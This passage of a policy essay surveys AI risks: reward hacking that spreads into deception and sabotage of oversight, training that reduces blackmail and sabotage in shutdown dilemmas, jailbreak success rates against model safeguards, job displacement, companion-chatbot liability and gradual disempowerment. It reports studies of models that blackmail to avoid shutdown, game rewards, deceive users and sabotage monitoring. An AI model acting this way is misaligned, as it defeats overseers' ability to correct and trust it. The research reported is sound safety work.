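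Other studies suggest that the spread is not always so wide. After Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it deceived more and sabotaged oversight more, but it scored zero on their main test of malice. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed up Anthropic's study with their own training instead of a company's production system. They reported some emergent misalignment, as reflected in their title, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Cheating can spread to other kinds of misbehavior, but how far it spreads depends on the model and the training.

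OpenAI's agents of July 2026 resemble the milder cases because they deceived and attacked to get a better score, and nobody has shown that a generally bad character caused this behavior.

Developers still have a clear remedy, which is to fix the exploitable exercise. If a model can learn to deceive users and sabotage research from one such exercise, fixing it does far more than reduce cheating. The remedy is targeted, because someone has to find and correct the particular exercise, but it acts on a common cause of cheating, deception and sabotage.

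### Does good behaviour spread too?

Good character might also spread from a few examples if bad character does. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Evans for the podcast, calls this possibility "emergent alignment" in her summary of the conversation. It would be very useful because nobody can write a training example for every situation in which an AI agent might do harm.

In OpenAI's study, Wang and colleagues took the model that had become malicious after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on good examples. About 120 samples of secure code eliminated almost all the malicious answers. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers malicious, although it has nothing to do with programming. However, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the insecure coding would still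 have needed a separate fix. The researchers warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test of whether good behaviour spreads. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 and other models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it blackmails him. The researchers used three such tests, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They concluded that the main problem was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so a model acting alone with tools relied on what it had learned from stories about AI. Models behaved worse if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

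As a first remedy, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well. The results below are averages over the three tests.

| Training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None of this training | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with good behaviour and reasoning about values | about 3% |
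| A larger set of the dilemmas with reasoning | about 1% |
| A small set of advice to users about their own ethical problems | about 1% |

Surprisingly, the dataset in the last row did as much good as a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times its size. In it, a user describes a problem, such as a goal that would be easier to reach by breaking a rule, and Claude gives thoughtful advice but never faces a dilemma itself.

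Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on test-like dilemmas improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit. The model that had practised giving advice did best in that audit. A developer who trained only on the dilemmas could easily have believed that the problem was solved, because after such training the test was no longer a reliable measure of how the model behaved elsewhere. This is a small example of the list problem, in which developers correct each failure they find and may be left with a model that avoids only those failures.

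Reasons seem to matter more than examples of good conduct. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave), the rate rose from about 1% to 19%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving admirably. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. This fits the evidence that models learn villainous characters from fiction, and suggests they can learn better ones the same way.

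Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in these tests. But in the summer, Anthropic (2026) searched for serious misbehaviour by AI agents in controlled tests of frontier models from six developers, and still found some. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

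Lindsey and Kutasov can both be right. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training carry over much better than others, but they ran only a few tests, on models that were already old. They also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat where its training rewards cheating. Lindsey has seen what happened when the company relied on such training in much more capable models. A developer deciding what to trust should give his observation more weight.

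Evans points out that a model is unacceptable if it sabotages its user's work even 5% of the time. Bad behaviour is therefore a serious problem even when it spreads only a little, so nobody can rely on a model's good behaviour until it has spread to nearly everything the model does.

Some targeted training works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for remedies for ten alignment failures, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best remedies significantly reduced each failure, held up on a test the agents had not used, and worked on models more than four times as large. Experienced human researchers given up to eight hours did less well. But these failures were already known and had good tests, and the agents' success doesn't help with failures nobody has thought to measure.

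### Safeguards against misuse

These experiments all concern models that misbehave on their own initiative, and it is less clear that misuse shares the same cause. Betley and colleagues also compared their insecure-code model with a "jailbroken" one, which they had trained to accept harmful requests. The two models behaved quite differently, and the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests. A model can therefore be malicious and keep its safeguards against misuse, which is a good reason not to treat malice and vulnerability to misuse as a single fault.

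There are still links between them. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature responds strongly to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that tell the model to play a character. Evans says that some models Anthropic trained without safeguards for internal testing turned out to be somewhat malicious themselves, which the company had not intended. OpenAI was similarly surprised by a version of GPT-4o that sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users.

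Safeguards against different kinds of misuse can also fail together. In May 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests the security of AI models, examined the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request made directly, but that simple techniques got around its safeguards 98–100% of the time in every domain tested, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The same technique worked in every domain, so the model in effect had one safeguard for all these hazards, and anyone who got past it could get help with any of them.

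Open-weight models are the worst case because nobody can correct a copy that someone has already downloaded. In August, researchers at Waterloo and FAR.AI were able to defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

Developers who run their own models can do much better. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no general way past their safeguards for less than about $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, and Grok's weakest domain cost $24 to break into. So joint failure is a weakness of particular models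 and isn't inevitable. Some domains may also be better protected than others within one model, so developers should test each one.

A government that wants better safeguards against misuse has good reason to treat the domains together. It could require developers to show that their safeguards withstand attack, which would help against both biological weapons and cyberattacks. The requirement would do much less about models that anyone can download, or about a model that causes harm without a malicious user.

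### Small models, old models and harms outside the model

Most of the evidence comes from models that companies have since replaced. Betley and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o and o3-mini, and Kutasov and colleagues experimented on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Claude's attempt to get past the data monitor targeted a small research model. Only the results on safeguards and Anthropic's summer tests concern models from 2026. The effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, so there is no reason to expect it to disappear as models improve, but we can't assume the remedies will keep working. A feature that identifies every misaligned version of GPT-4o may not do so after months of further training.

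Within these limits, the experiments support treating many forms of misalignment together. A developer can look for the same few internal features behind deception, sabotage and malicious advice, fix the training tasks that teach cheating, and train for good judgement instead of correcting failures one by one. Safeguards against misuse should also be handled together where one weakness allows misuse in several domains.

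But a common cause inside the model explains only the harm that the model does or helps with. Giving Claude a better character would not patch a hospital's computers, and a DNA supplier could still fail to screen its orders even if all AI systems behaved well. Alignment may even make job losses more likely, since an employer can replace staff more easily with a system that reliably does what it is told.

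## Job losses and companion chatbots: social harms with economic and legal remedies

An AI system can do exactly what its developer and its user want and still leave someone worse off. A company might stop hiring junior analysts because a reliable model does their work. A lonely teenager might come to depend on a companion chatbot.

Measures against dangerous models do little about job losses. Job loss isn't one of the four risks that Anthropic's proposed bill would require tests for, so a model that passed could be sold no matter how many jobs it replaced. Testing for job losses before release would be hard anyway, because they depend on what employers do with the model.

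### Hiring that never happened

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by researchers at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the American labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US, compares white-collar employment with the level it would have reached if its 2005 to 2019 growth had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) give the results in *1m+ missing jobs*. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million below that level. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to hires that companies never made, not layoffs.

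The 700,000 figure is a count, but the 1.5 million figure depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. There would be no gap if white-collar employment was already going to grow about two-thirds of a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019.

To link the gap to AI, the researchers looked at job advertisements. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its average since 2021, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. That pattern is consistent with AI being a cause, but the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The timing also raises doubt about AI's role, because finance, information and business services began cutting jobs long before AI threatened widespread losses (Axios, *The office job decline may solve a mystery of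 the 2020s economy*, 2026).

### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly helps people do their work.

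This is better evidence than a break in a trend, because a general slump should hurt young people in both groups. The gap also remained when the researchers left out technology companies and allowed for interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they allowed for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. The researchers call their findings early indicators and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

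Remote work is the most interesting rival explanation. Beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when they work from home, so a company that allows remote work may prefer to hire people who already know the job. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) point out that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home. Rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77. A researcher who measures only exposure to AI may therefore mistake the effect of remote work for the effect of AI.

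Lambert and Schindler compared AI and remote work as explanations for the fall in junior hiring, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they considered each factor separately, it seemed to explain a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires in occupations with high exposure, relative to those with low exposure. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

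In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for harm to employment among Americans who had just left college in the summer of 2026, the group people most expected AI to hurt. Graduates' unemployment rises every summer as a new class starts looking for work, so they compared it with previous summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. If, hypothetically, unemployment rose by two points among recent graduates and by one point among older ones, only the extra point would suggest a problem specific to beginners.

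They found no statistically significant rise on either comparison. They also found none after adding people who wanted a job but had stopped looking or hadn't started, a group the official unemployment rate leaves out. They did find some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop has a job, so she doesn't raise the unemployment rate, but she is missing from the payroll records of young programmers. Lambert and Schindler also measured the balance between junior and senior hires, which can stay the same while a company hires fewer of both, and their data end in 2025. As of mid-2026, AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from that of remote work, and there is no good evidence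 yet of mass unemployment.

Forecasts are much gloomier than this. According to Fairlie and Wu, Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, while Sam Altman has since said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic outlined three levels of disruption to the American job market. The loss of one in five white-collar jobs would take four years.

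### Who each remedy would help

In June, Anthropic published its framework for job displacement alongside Amodei's essay on policy, and promised the framework substantial financial backing. In the essay, Amodei recommends that governments do more as the problem grows. They would start by collecting better data on which jobs AI is displacing, then pay employers and workers to keep people in work, accepting some inefficiency because AI should make the economy more productive. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, they would provide long-term income support.

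That order makes sense while the size of the problem is in dispute. But many of the usual remedies help people who have lost a job, and most of the recent evidence is about people who never got one.

| Remedy | How it works | Someone laid off | Someone never hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Replaces part of past wages for a time | Helps | Usually doesn't apply |
| Wage insurance | Tops up pay in a new, worse-paid job | Helps | Doesn't apply |
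| Retention incentive | Cuts an employer's taxes if it avoids layoffs | May prevent the layoff | Doesn't help, and may reduce openings |
| Training grant | Pays for new skills | Helps if there are jobs to train for | Helps if employers will take beginners |
| Public job creation | Pays for work in areas of need | Helps | Helps |
| Basic income or capital account | Provides money regardless of work | Replaces some income | Provides some income |

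Amodei describes wage insurance that would pay $20,000 to someone who moved from a $70,000 job to a $50,000 one. This encourages people to start a new career rather than wait for a job as good as their last. It wouldn't help a graduate who has no previous salary. Retention incentives could even hurt graduates, because a company that gets a tax cut for keeping its current staff has less reason to replace someone with a beginner.

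Retraining is the most popular remedy, partly because almost nobody opposes it. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US, founded by a former Democratic commerce secretary and a former Republican governor, started with more than $500 million for education and training. Its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation. AI companies have an obvious reason to prefer training to a tax on AI, although RAISE US is also considering changes to corporate taxes.

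Training alone may not get people into the jobs that are growing. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may have to change jobs, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a licence, certificate or other credential. For a clerk who could already do much of a healthcare job, the remedy may be a quicker way to qualify, which a state legislature can provide without any policy on AI.

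Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would put full employment ahead of cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that people can demand better pay and conditions when employers compete for workers. Creating these jobs would help beginners as well as people who have lost jobs, but a government would have to keep funding them, and some people who hoped to become analysts would not want to work as carers.

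### Taxing AI and sharing its profits

A tax on AI could raise money for these schemes or discourage companies from replacing people, but it may not do both well. Suppose a junior clerk costs a company $50,000 a year and an AI system that does the same work costs $5,000. A 20% tax would raise the cost of the AI system to $6,000, which would bring in $1,000 but wouldn't save the clerk's job. The tax would have to be about 900% to make the clerk competitive. A small tax changes a company's decision only when a person and an AI system cost nearly the same.

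A tax on AI use would also fall on a nurse who uses AI to finish her paperwork. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right that employment holds up where AI helps workers, a government would not want to discourage this kind of use. It would need to distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them, though the same model in the same office may do both. Amodei suggests taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains. A higher capital gains tax requires no definition of AI and collects from anyone who profits from AI, but it also collects from many investors who have nothing to do with AI.

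Amodei also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone a share in the economy's investments. If AI moves income from wages to profits, people with an account would receive some of those profits. A new account takes years to grow, however, so it wouldn't cover immediate expenses such as rent. Neither an account nor a basic income gives people the purpose many find in work, which he thinks matters more than the money. They also wouldn't necessarily restore any influence people had because employers and governments needed their labour.

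### Would slower development save jobs?

Slower development could help if it gave people more time to adjust. New technologies have usually created new work, but Amodei fears that AI may advance too fast for that to happen in time. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that six million to 16 million workers may have to move, depending on how quickly companies adopt automation and how it affects the demand for labour.

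If their central figure of 11 million is spread over ten years, 1.1 million people need new work each year. If retraining, retirement and ordinary job changes can deal with 900,000 people a year, a number invented for this example, two million are still waiting at the end. Over 13 years, about 850,000 people need new work each year, and nobody is left waiting at the end.

Job losses depend mainly on how fast employers adopt AI, which a delay in training the next model would slow only indirectly. Companies can keep automating tasks with the models they already have. The fall in hiring that researchers are debating happened with models already on sale, so a pause in frontier development would not reverse it, though it might prevent further losses from more capable models. Employers may also be putting off hiring now because they expect a much better model next year. If so, a credible slowdown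 could help sooner, but that is a guess.

The case for a slowdown is therefore weaker here than for loss of control, where the danger comes more directly from what the newest models can do. If remote work is the main reason companies avoid hiring beginners, slowing AI would hardly help. Lambert and Schindler suggest better ways to supervise and teach people who work from home, and say that more dramatic policies would be needed if AI were the main cause.

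Fain (2026), in *No-Regrets Bets*, reports that Rachel Lipson wants policies to help people early in their careers even if AI's effect on jobs turns out to be limited. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favours targeted, adaptable measures over sweeping intervention, because the effects will be uneven.

### Character.AI and the limits of liability

Almost none of these remedies would help a teenager who has become dependent on a companion chatbot, a program that simulates an ongoing relationship with its user as a friend, partner or fictional character. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, among the best-known of these services, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters. Other families brought similar cases.

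Training can make a model better at noticing distress and refusing sexual role-play, so changing the model helps more with companion chatbots than with job losses. But the company decides whether to admit children, how long they can talk, and whether the product tries to draw them back when they leave. Slowing frontier AI development would not address these harms, since companion chatbots were popular years ago with models far weaker than today's.

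Garcia's lawyers relied on product liability, under which a company can owe damages for selling something with a dangerous design or inadequate warnings. Character.AI argued that a chatbot's words are protected speech. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The company and the families agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

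Liability is attractive because nobody has to foresee the product. Garcia's lawyers could use law that courts had developed for cars and power tools. But liability compensates people only after the harm, and only if the company can pay. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. People with claims against a bankrupt company often receive only part of what it owes them, and a buyer can usually take over the business without most of its old debts.

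### Age limits and private conversations

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Unlike a lawsuit, an age limit can prevent harm to children, but it doesn't protect vulnerable adults and works only if the company knows who is a child. To catch children who lie about their age, a company can ask for identity documents, scan faces or guess ages from how people write, but each method gives it more personal information about all its users.

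When Character.AI went bankrupt, its records of users' conversations with chatbots, including things they might not tell a friend, became an asset it could sell. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of these chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that user data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

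A companion chatbot company has to know which users are children to protect them, but the more it knows about all its users, the more data it can sell or lose. A privacy rule would reduce this conflict if it required the company to delete proof of age after checking it and banned the sale of conversations without consent.

California chose a narrower set of duties in SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires companies that run companion chatbots to:

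- tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors

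A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. This is easier than suing under product liability, where a family has to prove that the design was defective. But the extra protection for minors applies only when the company knows that a user is a minor, which gives the company a reason not to find out. The reminder every three hours is also a modest intervention, because a child will already have been talking to the chatbot for three hours when the first one appears.

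### How finely to divide

Job losses and companion chatbots have little in common except AI, though they are often grouped under headings such as "social disruption". They need different remedies, such as wage insurance for job losses and age limits for chatbots. A government that gave both to a "social effects of AI" office would need to staff it with labour economists and child psychologists, whose work would overlap little.

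Williams and Winters (2025), in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, make the general case for treating AI risks separately. They work for the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America, two American advocacy groups. They point out that "AI" can mean companion chatbots, rent-setting software, number-plate readers and much else, and that none of that year's "AI bills" regulated all of it. The broad term makes every bill look like a vote on technological progress. A legislator who wants to protect children from a chatbot then has to answer the charge that she is delaying a cure for cancer, which helps companies that would rather have no rules.

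Williams and Winters recommend laws that target a specific technology, setting or harm. Legislatures could criminalise fake intimate images made without the subject's consent, require developers to test automated decision systems for accuracy and bias, and ban chatbots from practising therapy. Voters can understand each of these laws and judge whether it works.

People don't use chatbots only for the purposes they are sold for. Williams and Winters list companion chatbots and mental health chatbots separately, but someone in despair may confide in either, or in a general assistant. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. According to their complaint, he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. A law that covered only apps sold as companions would have missed that case. California partly avoids this problem by defining a companion chatbot by what it can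 do, which includes meeting a user's social needs over many conversations. But it exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and some voice assistants, and companies will argue about each exemption. Amodei's experience with fixed lists of safety requirements, which missed some of the largest risks, suggests that legislation would always lag behind new products.

That is a good reason to keep a general duty, such as product liability, beneath the specific rules, but not to regulate everything called AI in the same way. Williams and Winters' approach also allows for rules about a harm or a setting, which tend to last longer than rules about a product. For example, a ban on encouraging a child to self-harm applies to a companion chatbot, a homework helper or any later product.

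A government can divide job losses too finely by asking what caused each one. For decades, the US Trade Adjustment Assistance program gave extra help to workers who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade, and officials had to investigate whether trade was to blame. In a similar program for AI, officials would have to decide whether AI was to blame at each office, when Lambert and Schindler could not fully settle AI's role with data on 243 million hires. A graduate who can't find a first job needs the same help whether the cause is AI, remote work or high interest rates. The cause matters much more when deciding whether to tax AI or slow it down, since neither would do much for her if AI isn't the reason she can't find work.

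## Gradual disempowerment: the argument that separate harms add up

Some researchers think many AI harms interact, so that each looks manageable to the people responsible for it, but together they could produce a catastrophe that nobody had listed as a risk. For example, a graduate who can't find a first job earns no wage for the government to tax. If enough people are in her position, the government will have to find its money elsewhere, and it may then care less about what they want. A basic income would replace their wages but wouldn't restore that influence.

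### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University distinguishes two ways AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing the resources people need to live. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, which weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where many minor emissions add up to serious harm.

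Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what is true, governments watch their citizens closely, and hackers can take over household appliances. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

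The cyberattack does so much damage because the other harms came first. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a blackout leads to collapse only if backup power, the financial system and public order all fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing on its own. If the failures are independent, all three happen in one in 1,000 blackouts. If each failure raises the chance of the next to 50%, all three happen in one in 40. An official who assessed only one of these systems, assuming the other two were working, would find the same 10% in both cases.

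The calculation also shows that a targeted remedy can still work. Halving the chance that backup power fails would halve the risk of collapse, even if nobody did anything about disinformation.

Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment in which almost every safeguard fails. Critics can object that humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

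### The risk fragmentation problem

Kasirzadeh uses the term "risk fragmentation problem" for the blind spots that arise when separate groups study separate AI risks. People who assess bias or privacy rarely work with people who assess catastrophes, so harms can build up without either group noticing. Listing more risks would not solve this, because someone would still have to work out how the risks affect one another. The 24 subdomains in the MIT repository form 276 pairs, far too many to study in detail.

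Kasirzadeh proposes governing the two kinds of risk differently. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do to detect dangers to the whole banking system. For decisive risks, she wants central oversight of advanced AI development, with international monitoring and emergency plans, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. She leaves open how anyone would know that accumulated harm was approaching a dangerous threshold.

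These arrangements could conflict. In her scenario, inequality has grown partly because a handful of companies control AI. Strict central oversight meant to reduce decisive risk could entrench those companies, and so might increase an accumulative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar warning about nonproliferation.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that, unlike Kasirzadeh's collapse, needs no triggering event and could happen even if each AI system does exactly what its user asks.

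"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also simply by being necessary. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator depends on soldiers who will obey. Cultures need people to pass them on, so an ideology that destroyed all its believers would normally die out with them, but it could survive if AI systems kept spreading it.

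If AI can do all this work, people lose much of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome "relative disempowerment", in which people may be richer than they are today but control a shrinking share of the economy and of political decisions. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet even basic needs, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an existential risk because people might never regain their influence.

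Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between these systems can spread the damage. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying against rules that would protect the remaining workers. The same connections might also be expected to limit the damage, since governments regulate companies and voters can remove governments.

### From jobs to tax revenue to political influence

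One loop of this kind has five steps:

1. Employers replace workers with AI, and income moves from wages to profits.
2. The government collects less tax from workers.
3. It makes up the difference by taxing AI and the profits from it.
4. It depends less on its citizens' work, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them.
5. Citizens have less power to demand jobs or a share of the profits, and employers replace more of them.

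The loop may not begin as soon as income shifts from wages to profits. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), wages in a competitive economy can rise while that share falls, so a falling share wouldn't prove that workers were worse off. Rising wages wouldn't disprove the argument, though, because they might not last. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages grow for some time and then collapse before AI can do every task.

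Replacing workers with AI can reduce tax revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) puts tax at about a third of the cost of employing someone, so a job that costs an employer $60,000 a year brings in about $20,000 in tax. If an AI agent did the job for $6,000 and the company kept the other $54,000 as profit, a 21% profits tax would bring in about $11,300. It would bring in nothing if the company reported the profit abroad.

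Several people have proposed taxing AI use to fill the gap. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo suggested a 10% surcharge on what customers pay to use models, with the money reserved for displaced workers. Amodei has raised the possibility of a 3% levy on revenue from model use.

Such a tax would help the budget and the workers, but the government would then depend on AI for more of its income. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. If the state becomes the main distributor of wealth from AI, citizens will depend on it more than it depends on them. The tax could therefore reduce people's political influence even as it makes up for their lost income.

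*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) starts from the same worry and concludes that governments should adopt the tax soon, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. Both arguments can be right if an early law gives people money that a later government can't easily take back. The capital accounts Amodei mentions might do this better than an annual payment, because people would own the assets.

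The evidence that governments neglect citizens they don't need comes mainly from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. The token-tax paper says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia, a high-income country that is a better example of relative disempowerment, since many of its citizens live comfortably but can't vote out their rulers. Norway is a counterexample, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that established institutions can survive a new source of revenue, but Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their government still needs them.

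### Competition as a common cause

Competition could keep this loop going even if nobody wants the result. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a government may fear falling behind rivals that automate their armies.

Hendrycks and his colleagues had already linked competition to other AI risks in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They named four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, AI races, unsafe organisations and rogue AI. In their examples, races often make the other three worse. A company in a hurry might spend less on security, for instance, and someone might then leak its model to a criminal.

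*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would create three dangers: a rival could win, the two countries could go to war, and people could lose control of AI. War becomes more likely partly because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Both sides may think they would win, or one may attack early for fear that the other is about to pull ahead. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, so they want the United States to avoid provoking it.

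Some experimental evidence indicates that competition makes people less careful. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. A simple game can't show how the head of an AI company would behave, but it suggests that warnings alone may not slow down someone who is losing.

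Knowing why developers hurry helps in choosing a remedy. The economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the prize for winning from the harm a disaster would do to people outside the company. Making companies liable would address that harm but leave the prize in place. An agreement to slow down could address both, but the paper cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make such an agreement harder to sustain. That is a good argument for the embedded evaluators Amodei wants.

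Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Competition and dangerous capabilities tied as the most severe. The experts gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. When they assumed practical safeguards, five other risks stayed above 10% but competition did not, so they evidently thought people could reduce that risk.

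Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that competition between countries would make governments careless about accidents. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, where an accident mostly harms the country responsible. The comparison is reasonable for AI in a hospital but less convincing for a frontier model that could escape its developer's control. They don't apply it to military AI.

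Competition is also less of a single cause than it sounds, because AI developers compete to train better models, employers compete to cut costs, and governments compete for military advantage. An agreement among developers would leave the other two kinds of competition in place.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only feedback that makes matters worse. The people in their scenarios put up little resistance, although workers have often fought disruptive technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and striking American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union may absorb job losses better than the United States because it protects workers more.

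But workers can win a strike only while their employer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could help a government predict and suppress protest. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, before most people have noticed a problem. Jedlička's alternative isn't very reassuring either, since he thinks conflict over AI could itself be one of the most serious disruptions.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues that if most people lost power, a small group of owners and officials would probably gain it, because by default people own AI systems and receive the profits. The author guesses that a world in which aligned AI leaves everyone powerless is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. On this view, gradual disempowerment is mostly a new way for those two familiar risks to come about.

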